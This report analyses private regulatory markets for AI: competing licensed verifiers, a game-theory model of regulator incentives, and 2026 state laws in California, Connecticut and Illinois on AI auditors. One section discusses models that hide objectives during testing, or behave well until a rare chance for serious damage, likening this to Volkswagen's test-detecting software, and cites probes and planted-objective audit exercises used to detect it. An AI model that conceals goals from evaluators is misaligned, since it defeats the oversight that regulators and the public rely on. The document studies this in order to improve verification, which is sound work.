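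Suppose an aviation agency sets a maximum rate of successful attacks. A private regulator could test each client's model against a secret collection of attack types, so that clients can't prepare for the exact test. It could also help clients with adversarial training, which means training the model on doctored images until they stop fooling it. Adversarial training is expensive and can make the drone worse at its ordinary work. If one regulator meets the limit for $2 million per client (an invented figure) and a rival finds a way to meet it for $1 million, drone makers will move to the rival. When a client moves, its old regulator has to hand over the test sets and results, which keeps the cost of switching low.

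The agency can stage its own attacks to find out whether the cheaper regulator is saving money by skipping tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, it needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. This takes modest effort, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack the agency thought to try.

### What stops a race to the laxest regulator

A developer that picks its own regulator has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same incentive when they chose and paid their own auditors. Clark and Hadfield propose several safeguards against developers choosing lenient regulators.

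The first is the license itself, which requires applicants to show that their methods work and that no AI company controls them. An agency can fairly easily check who owns a private regulator, but it is harder to predict how the regulator will treat a client that provides half its income, or whether a new method will work before anyone has used it.

After licensing a regulator, the government checks its results. This assumes that the government can measure those results and trace them to the right regulator, which is hard with only a handful of developers, though easy with thousands of drones. Suppose a good regulator holds each client to a 10% chance of a serious incident per year, while a bad one lets the chance rise to 20%. If each has two clients, the good regulator's clients can be expected to have two incidents over ten years and the bad one's four. But about a quarter of the time,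 the good regulator's clients would by chance have at least as many incidents as the bad one's.

The government's ultimate sanction against a private regulator is to revoke its license, which deters only if the government would actually do it. Credit rating agencies show how this can become an empty threat. From the 1970s, US financial rules relied increasingly on the ratings of a few approved agencies. In the same decade, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. They rated Enron highly until it went bankrupt in 2001, and gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. By then, so many rules depended on the ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval. Congress had also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of the ratings.

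Clark and Hadfield would also protect competition by capping each regulator's market share and making it easy for developers to switch. This helps only if the other safeguards work. When government reliably enforces a minimum standard, easy switching rewards the regulator that meets it most cheaply, but without that enforcement it helps developers escape strict regulators. Similarly, after errors damaged the reputation of the rating agency Standard & Poor's, it won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

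The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are another warning for regulatory markets. The Federal Aviation Administration had let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. One inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these employees reviewed the work of nine in fiscal year 2014. An independent private regulator would remove the conflict of interest of employees certifying their own employer's aircraft, but the agency would still need enough staff to oversee the regulator.

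They also offer two more hopeful precedents. Five countries, including the United States and Japan, accept a single private audit of a medical device maker, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711. This growth shows that manufacturers like the program, but not that it makes devices safer. England and Wales have come closest to the full model. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, which numbered nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. But a solicitor can't easily move to the barristers' regulator without retraining, so there has been little competition or innovation.

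### A game between regulators and developers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study whether private regulators would bother to become good at their job. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government that pays the regulators. In the main example, the game goes like this:

1. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, which leaves it 1 unit worse off. A good regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and a poor one catches none.
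2. Companies see which kind of regulator they face, and then decide whether to develop AI safely.
3. Pairs of companies race for a prize. Skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, but brings a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.
4. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.

Leaving out a small short-term profit, the companies' payoffs work out as follows.

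| | Poor regulator | Good regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies safe | 49 each | 49 each |
| One safe, one unsafe | Safe −1, unsafe 60 | Safe 39, unsafe 44 |
| Both unsafe | 30 each | 19 each |

With a poor regulator, the companies are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the medieval traders. Each does better by skipping safety whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 49. With a good regulator, each does better by being safe. If the other values stay the same, catching about 40% of unsafe companies is enough to make companies that copy their successful rivals more likely to be safe than unsafe.

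The difficulty is getting regulators to invest, which depends on how government pays them. Bova and colleagues compare two methods. A "bounty" pays the regulator 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment gives it 1.2 units for each company it oversees, but government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

Bounties fail, even though paying regulators only for results sounds efficient. Companies learn to behave safely under a good regulator and unsafely under a poor one. A good regulator then has nobody to catch, collects no bounties and loses the 1 unit it invested, while a poor one breaks even. So regulators stop investing, and companies go back to skipping safety. A larger bounty would not help because good regulators would still be unable to collect it.

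Under vigilant payments, a good regulator keeps its 1.2 units and nets 0.2, while a poor one forfeits the payment and nets nothing. Investing in quality is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost. Bova and colleagues simulated regulators and companies that imitate their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Good regulators and safe companies became common but did not displace all the others. If companies become habitually safe regardless of which regulator oversees them, a regulator can cut its spending and still keep the payment, and unsafe development can then return.

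Regulation is also worthwhile only within a certain range of risk, from about a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster at a speed advantage of 1.5. Above that range, companies are careful without a regulator. Below it, skipping safety benefits society in the model because the speed is worth the risk, so any attempt to stop it is overregulation. These thresholds assume that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it, which is wrong for a frontier developer. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders, regulation was worthwhile across a wider range of risks, and overregulation mattered much less.

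Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies at the same rate. The government regulator deterred more unsafe development, but it kept punishing companies even where speed was the better outcome in the model. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing when they could not deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count that as an advantage, but it is much less attractive to anyone who thinks the danger is large.

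The vigilant scheme rests on a strong assumption, which is that government always learns when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. Suppose that it learns of only a fraction q of the misses. A poor regulator then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − q, and investing in quality pays only if

g × q > extra cost of quality.

With a payment of 1.2 and a cost of 1, government has to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers only a tenth, the payment must be over ten times the extra cost. Bova and colleagues say that government would need to monitor AI companies independently, but a government that can find most of the misses could do much of the regulating itself.

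The model also assigns each company a regulator, so companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect companies would pay more for favorable treatment, but leave collusion and capture to future work. Their results therefore address whether regulators would invest in detection, but not whether companies would race to the laxest regulator.

### A voluntary version, with a shield from lawsuits

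*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing private regulators but makes joining voluntary. In return for joining, a developer is protected from tort claims (lawsuits by injured people seeking damages) over what its users do. For example, if a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. A certified developer would be protected from this suit unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, was based on a similar bargain.

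The private body would publish technical standards, audit each developer against them once a year, and withdraw the certificate of any that failed. Government would periodically review the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations. The standards would cover everything a frontier developer does, including its internal procedures, because individual models change too quickly to be a good basis for rules.

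Ball prefers licensed private regulators to a single public one partly because of lobbying. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, media companies and many others, and they could all press one powerful agency for rules that slow AI down. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable agency. Export controls on AI chips have had support from both parties, yet the bureau that enforces them is underfunded and uses outdated computers.

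Developers must join under the Clark and Hadfield model, but Ball's scheme is voluntary, so a developer will join only if the lawsuits it expects to avoid would cost more than certification. Suppose certification costs $15 million a year, including the extra safety work. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $40 million a year will join. If courts usually dismiss such claims, reducing the expected cost to $5 million, it will stay out. The scheme therefore needs a serious threat of lawsuits against developers that don't join. The shield is also worth less to a start-up that could never pay for a catastrophe anyway than to a rich company.

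The liability shield also limits how severely the private body can punish a developer. A developer that loses its certificate returns to ordinary liability, as if it had never joined, so the private body can take away only the value of membership, as under the law merchant.

How much the public gives up depends on how well tort law works. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes it as inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate before harm occurs. If tort law is that weak, the shield sacrifices little deterrence, but victims could still lose compensation unless insurance is compulsory. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the market-based approach but sees limits once AI becomes transformative or a matter of national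 security. For example, a developer whose main customer is a defense ministry may have little reason to worry about private lawsuits.

| | Clark and Hadfield's market | Ball's voluntary version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the rules | Private bodies write standards |
| Who sees the evidence? | The private regulator; government audits it | The private body, in yearly audits |
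| Who decides that there was a breach? | The private regulator | The private body; courts decide on gross negligence |
| What follows from a breach? | Fines, orders, loss of permission to operate | Loss of the shield |
| Who pays the enforcer? | The developer | Private money, possibly from philanthropists |

### Can outsiders measure the outcomes?

The market in its original form works only if government can state outcomes that outsiders can measure. Government can do this in the drone example, but not for many of the worst risks from frontier models.

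Some laws and guidelines now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that it will not escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's behavior can't provide this evidence. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden objective. If models with hidden objectives would pass every test, a pass leaves the chance at 5%, however many tests there are. If the tests would expose half of those models, a pass lowers it to about 2.6%.

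Carmakers have exploited a similar weakness. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced its cars' emissions only during them. Researchers helped expose the company by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Regulators can also monitor an AI model in ordinary use, but if the model would misbehave only when it had a rare chance to do serious damage, they might see nothing wrong until the damage was done.

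Seth and Sankarapu think behavioral tests are enough to set limits on bias, to check a specific kind of robustness, or to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Resistance to doctored images, the subject of the drone example, is something tests can measure well. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, that proves the model can do so. So a private regulator could often prove that a model is dangerous, but rarely that it is safe.

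Outside assessors could check more claims if they had better access. Seth and Sankarapu define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a claim requires and the access that outside assessors can get. Each of the seven laws and guidelines they examined closely included at least one claim that outsiders could not check with the access developers usually gave in 2024 and 2025. They cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to the model's internals, and Seth and Sankarapu think such methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone.

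An agency may have no catastrophes to count, and it has no equivalent of the 3,000 staged attacks that would test a drone. To show with 95% confidence that a frontier model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, it would need about 3,000 model-years of operation without one. With ten such models in use at a time, that would take about 300 years, and the models would change within a year. The agency could count smaller incidents instead, but private regulators would then concentrate on preventing those rather than catastrophes.

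Hadfield and Clark give a partial answer in an example about biological weapons. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find their flaws. A group of experts would then license companies whose work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to misuse for making biological weapons. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more.

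This is workable, but it replaces a measured outcome with expert judgment. Like naming an outsider to decide what "safe enough" means, it makes the scheme depend on the quality of the experts. It also brings back some of the technical deficit, since government must find people who can tell good red-teaming from bad. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need more expertise. Still, a small group that judges a few red-teaming companies would be easier to assemble than an agency that tests every model.

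The experts could rely less on opinion if they tested the regulators directly. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams had to find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. A licensing agency could run such exercises regularly and publish how many planted flaws each private regulator found. It could then estimate the detection rate, the number that matters most in the model of Bova and colleagues, without waiting for a disaster. The estimate would probably be too high, because flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, but it would still help identify the worst regulators.

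### A handful of regulators for a handful of developers

The proposal is weaker for frontier AI because only a few companies train frontier models, a problem that better measurement would not fix. Clark and Hadfield point out that government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. That would meaningfully reduce government's work for drones or hiring software, but frontier AI might have almost as many regulators as developers. Government would then have an extra layer to oversee and not much less work.

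Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it polices, would also be more likely. If six developers were split evenly among three regulators, each would have two clients and would lose at least half its income if the larger one left. Limits on market share would prevent any one regulator from dominating, but leave all of them small and dependent on their clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given type of AI.

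The supply of qualified regulators is also limited. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, to grow with help from donors or attract investors as start-ups. Growth can create new conflicts of interest. Gryphon Scientific, which assessed bioweapon risks for Anthropic in 2023, became part of the consulting firm Deloitte the next year, and a large consultancy may want to sell other services to the developers it assesses. US law limits this conflict for financial auditors.

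Hadfield and Clark's main reply is that the market should be global. Several countries could license the same private regulators, each holding them to its own goals, which would give the regulators more customers and make it harder for a developer to corrupt the system by winning over one government. In frontier AI, a global market would still make corruption harder, but it would add few customers because more countries would not bring many more frontier developers. Private regulators could find other customers among the many companies that build products on frontier models, though these companies would need different kinds of oversight.

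They also expect rival regulators to expose each other's cheating. A regulator that loses a client to a suspiciously cheap competitor has good reason to complain, and its old files on that client might support the complaint. But the old regulator would not see what the competitor did afterwards, so government would still have to investigate.

None of these measures helps if government does not want to enforce the rules. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model can't create the political will to regulate the technology industry, or stop a country from going easy on its developers for fear of falling behind China. Legislators might also intervene too much, dictating the detailed rules themselves after a serious accident. Developers who expected this would have less reason to cooperate with private regulators in the meantime.

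## The first state laws on private verifiers: California, Connecticut and Illinois

In 2026 three US states each wrote a different part of the private-regulator idea into law. In May Connecticut enacted a small pilot program, in July Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, and in September California created an official title for verifiers. California and Connecticut call the verifier an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government has approved to assess AI systems. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not approve the auditors. California's law took the longest to pass, and its author rewrote it several times, partly because of an argument about lawsuits.

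### California's first plan: inspection in exchange for immunity

State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, began in 2025 as a trade. A developer would let a private body inspect its model, and people whom the model later injured would lose most of their right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, describes the mechanism:

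1. A private body sends the state attorney general a plan for auditing AI models and reducing their risks.
2. The attorney general assesses the plan, the body's staff and its independence from the AI industry, and can designate it for three years.
3. The body certifies models and applications that meet its requirements, and withdraws the certificate from any that stop meeting them.
4. If a certified model injures someone or damages property, the certificate defeats the victim's claim, unless the misconduct was intentional.

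This shield was wider than the one in Dean Ball's proposal, which left developers open to claims of recklessness and gross negligence. It also covered companies that used a certified model but hadn't developed it. The committee's staff imagined a firm that puts certified driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the firm or the developer. Such a firm would do best not to look for problems, because its findings might help prove intent.

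The state would have had little control over the verifiers. The attorney general could not have changed an applicant's plan, and each verifier would have audited its own independence. The worst penalty for a careless verifier would have been losing its designation, and the staff expected verifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify, and that it was one of them.

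Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill because of the shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts did not need it. If a verifier sets good standards, a developer can already argue in court that it took proper care by following them. The shield would change the result mainly when the standards were poor, which is when victims most need to sue. A defender of the bill could reply that developers want to know their liability before they release a model, and that a jury can only decide it afterwards. But the bill provided that certainty by making it harder for victims to recover damages, and it had no compensation fund or insurance requirement to make up for this.

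Business groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain from the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the terms "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill kept industry out of the verifying bodies. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the state to rely on established standards organizations. Their opposition suggests that immunity may attract companies less than its designers assume, at least when it comes with unpredictable standards.

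McNerney agreed to an amendment that narrowed the protection from liability. A certificate would create only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and it would no longer protect other companies that used the model. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption therefore gave the developer almost no protection, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and that evidence would usually be enough to overcome it.

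Suppose a hypothetical developer expects $40 million a year in misuse claims, and certification would cost it $15 million a year. It gains by joining only if the certificate reduces the expected cost of claims by more than 37.5%. Complete immunity would probably do that, but a presumption that disappears when the plaintiff offers ordinary evidence probably would not.

### From a commission to a title

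By January 2026 the bill centered on a new state commission on AI standards and safety, which would designate the verifiers, now called IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no legal protection for developers among the bill's provisions, although the attached cost estimate still mentions the presumption. IVOs would certify models and could adopt regulations. TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". This was true, because the bill no longer offered developers anything definite in return for submitting to an inspection. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7.

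The list of opponents then shrank. In January it still included the Consumer Attorneys, the Children's Advocacy Institute and other public-interest groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which staff prepared for a hearing on July 1, lists only three opponents, all of them business groups. The bill had changed in other ways by then, and some groups may not have written in again. Still, this is what one would expect if the public-interest groups had objected mainly to the shield.

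In the version before the Assembly committee, a seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether a system complied with California law, and an advanced one would test whether it went well beyond that. Ordinary auditors could apply the first, while IVOs would specialize in the second. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge technical standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process, with public comment and review by the courts. The committee's staff suggested that working groups could draft the standards instead of the commission.

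McNerney went further and gave up both the commission and the two standards. The Senate approved the final text on August 30 by 37 votes to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how an auditor applies to become an IVO, what qualifies it and how it could lose that status. The agency must consider at least the applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from a developer if the payment does not depend on the result.

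The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and funding. The law sets no corresponding rules for models. It does not define an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to publish assessment results, and it expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

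If an injured person sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had described as existing law. In about sixteen months, the legal protection had shrunk from near-total immunity to one piece of evidence among others.

### Why California wanted auditors before audits

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first such AI safety law in the nation, though Connecticut had enacted its own program for IVOs in May. SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything, but it can still be useful if it removes an obstacle to later laws, as the Assembly committee's staff thought it would.

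The staff listed several California bills that had initially required AI audits but lost the requirement before passage, among them SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. By July 2026, no bill with such a requirement had become law there. Trade associations said they opposed the audits because there was barely an auditing profession to do the work, with no common procedures, no rules of conduct and no way to discipline an auditor who did a bad job. The staff took this to be the main obstacle. If they were right, it makes sense to create the profession first, although a company that wants to avoid audits can always find a new reason why the auditors are not ready.

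A second law, which Newsom signed the same day, deals with discipline. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, orders the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must also follow rules of independence:

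- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the same client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- Nobody who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months may work on the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law drops that ban. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. This matters more in AI than in ordinary accounting, because frontier developers would often like to hire the people who can assess frontier models.

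Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law treats accountants separately. Those who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy most of the law, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long policed conflicts of interest, but they have much less experience testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

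AB 1405 requires an auditor to state what it could not check, which should make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. But the auditor delivers the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to show it to anyone else, so a developer can keep an unfavorable report private.

### Connecticut's certificate for the courtroom

Connecticut enacted its program on May 27, 2026, as part of an act on online safety, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Participation is voluntary here too, but verification gives a developer something it can use in court. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes the pilot as the state Senate amended it in April. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, and the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs.

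Each applicant names the risks it wants to check. For each risk, it must propose a definition of an acceptable level, a way of measuring that level, a numerical target and a source for the target. For example, an IVO might propose that a medical chatbot give dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations (an invented target), and explain how it would run the conversations. The department then signs an agreement with the IVO that sets the scope of its program and minimum standards for its audits.

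In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, government sets the outcomes, but Connecticut lets the private body propose them. A small state department therefore doesn't have to decide how safe a medical chatbot should be, but it does have to judge whether an applicant has chosen outcomes that are easy to meet. With up to five applicants, it can at least compare their proposals.

The developer's benefit is narrow. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can show the court that an IVO had verified the model, but only if the IVO was approved to check for that kind of harm. The developer loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The evidence is not admissible in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

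A judge might well have admitted such evidence without the statute, so the clause may give developers little. But its conditions give the IVO some power, because a developer that ignores an instruction to fix a fault risks having no certificate to present in its next lawsuit. The threat will matter most to companies that expect to be sued often, such as makers of public chatbots, and least to a company that worries mainly about a single catastrophe.

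The department can withdraw its approval of an IVO if the IVO's checks are ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. IVOs must share data with the attorney general and report every year, which gives the state some independent view of their work. Bova and colleagues' game suggests that good verifiers will earn more than poor ones only if the state has such a view.

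The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, a year and a half after it starts. By then the state can tell whether developers have signed up, but probably not whether the certificate helps in court, because an injury would first have to lead to a lawsuit that gets as far as a judge's ruling on evidence.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires developers to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. California and New York had already imposed safety and transparency duties on large developers, but neither required a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

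The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed routes include helping someone make a biological weapon. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill (the text as it left its first chamber), gives the details of the audit. The audit duty applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates.

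From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has met these duties. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with frontier safety experts, but it does not need a license, and the state has no say in the auditor's selection.

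The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking. A leak could help a thief or a rival, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to document a complicated failure.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. This last requirement is directly relevant to the problem of a safety lead being employed by the company they oversee. An auditor could report, for example, that a company's head of safety has a formal veto that managers have overruled twice.

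Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the company only has to provide the redacted version. The attorney general, the only official who can sue, may therefore know less than the auditor and may have to learn the rest from a whistleblower. The bill protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger.

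Only the attorney general can sue for the bill's main penalties. The bill does not give private people a right to sue over violations. Grounds for a suit include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about compliance, and breaking the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can also itself charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement about its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it.

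These fines are tiny compared with the potential gains. In the invented example of a developer that gains $200 million by skipping a promised test and has a 15% overall chance of being punished, Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation would cost the developer $150,000 on average. Even if punishment were certain, the developer would have to commit 68 violations before the maximum fines exceeded the gain. If an audit cost $2 million, also an invented figure, a developer could save money in the first year by paying the fine instead of hiring an auditor.

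Large developers will probably hire a verifier anyway. Refusing would openly break a law that two of them supported, and customers, investors and other regulators would notice. The weakness of the fine matters more for breaches that stay hidden, because those bring no bad publicity.

The bill penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks and lists the topics a framework must cover, but it does not specify how strict a framework must be. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as the EU's rule on codes of conduct does. Companies must publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, which may at least embarrass those that weaken an existing one.

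### A title, a benefit and a duty

The three laws differ in what they offer and to whom. California offers verifiers a title that customers or later laws may make valuable. Connecticut offers developers a modest benefit in court. Illinois imposes a duty on developers and offers them nothing in return.

| | California | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | No | No | Yes, if large enough |
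| Who writes the terms? | A state agency writes criteria for verifiers; nobody sets terms for models | The IVO proposes targets; the state agrees the scope and minimum standards | The legislature lists topics; the developer writes its own framework |
| Who sees the evidence? | The verifier | The IVO, which shares data with the attorney general | The auditor; the state and public see a redacted report |
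| Who decides that there was a breach? | Nobody | The IVO | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing under these laws | Loss of a useful piece of evidence | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Who pays the enforcer? | The developer pays the verifier | Probably the developer | The developer pays the auditor and a share of the state's costs |

The voluntary laws in California and Connecticut are likely to attract developers that are already careful, since they can pass most easily. A developer with something to hide can stay out of both, and only Illinois can force it to accept an audit. Illinois's law is therefore the most important of the three for frontier AI, despite its small fines.

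The laws could also support each other. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could choose an auditor that California has designated as an IVO, which would provide some evidence of competence that Illinois doesn't. No law requires this, and the first Illinois audits may well start before California has designated anyone. California's deadline for its IVO criteria is January 1, 2028, the same day Illinois's audit duty begins.

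### The federal versions

Two proposals in Congress would each combine official recognition of private verifiers with a requirement that developers use them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would get unredacted documents and access to staff. It would check compliance and assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate.

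The center would receive the results, and could refer a developer to the US attorney general or discipline a bad verifier. This would fill several of the gaps in the Illinois law. A government body would vouch for the auditor and read its findings, and a developer could no longer be sure of passing by writing an easy framework for itself. The drawback is that the IVO would have a good deal of discretion, because it would have to decide what "adequate" means.

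The FRONTIER AI Act, the second federal proposal, also relies on licensed IVOs. Unlike the state laws, the federal proposals would give verifiers immunity and override state law.

One argument for immunity is that a small nonprofit could never pay for the damage if it missed a catastrophic flaw, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to its incentives and may deter it from doing the work at all. But a large accounting or consulting firm can pay, and fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason to spend more time on a doubtful finding. If Congress removes that fear, only the risk of losing its license is left to discipline the firm, and the government may hesitate to revoke a license when there are only a handful of qualified verifiers.

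A federal override would spare developers from following different rules in every state, a problem TechNet emphasized when it opposed SB 813, citing Connecticut's pilot and another IVO proposal in Ohio. But Congress might also replace Illinois's audits with something weaker. Illinois's bill offers a less sweeping solution, allowing a developer to follow a federal rule instead if the state finds that the rule is at least substantially equivalent and also requires independent audits.

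Neither proposal has become law. When Newsom signed the California laws, he called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations" (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Until it does, developers will have to plan for the state laws.

### Whether the assessments would be worth having

The Assembly committee's staff thought outside evaluation could reveal hidden risks "only if auditors have the expertise, independence, access, and standards" to do it properly. In its 2025 report *Assessing AI*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, also drew attention to scope, meaning whether an assessor looks for any kind of problem or checks one specific claim.

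Illinois falls furthest behind the federal draft in the scope of its audits. An auditor checking compliance can find that a developer ran every test in its framework without assessing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader review, which the committee's staff quote at length. An evaluator would publish an opinion on the developer's own risk report, including whether the evaluator agreed with the report's overall level of risk and whether the redactions were justified. A developer could comply with every Illinois rule and still receive an unfavorable opinion under this proposal.

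Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but no comparable body of rules exists for frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and reasonably disagree about whether it had substantially complied. California's working groups may eventually supply some of the missing standards.

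Verifiers have good access in Illinois, apart from the limits on note-taking, and would have better access under the federal draft. California's laws give a verifier no right to see anything, so a developer can decide what to show when it negotiates the contract. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose gaps in their evidence, which helps a little if the client chooses to publish the report.

Expertise will be scarce everywhere. Six large developers would need only six audits a year under Illinois's rules and twelve under the federal draft, but each audit would occupy people who understand both auditing and frontier models. The developers compete for the same people and can usually pay them more.

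The laws do least to make auditors independent of developers. They forbid the cruder conflicts of interest, such as a fee that depends on a clean report, but a developer in Illinois still chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Anthropic's plan suggested government money or pooled funding to end that dependence, but none of the three states provided for either.

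## Who pays the auditor: the pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

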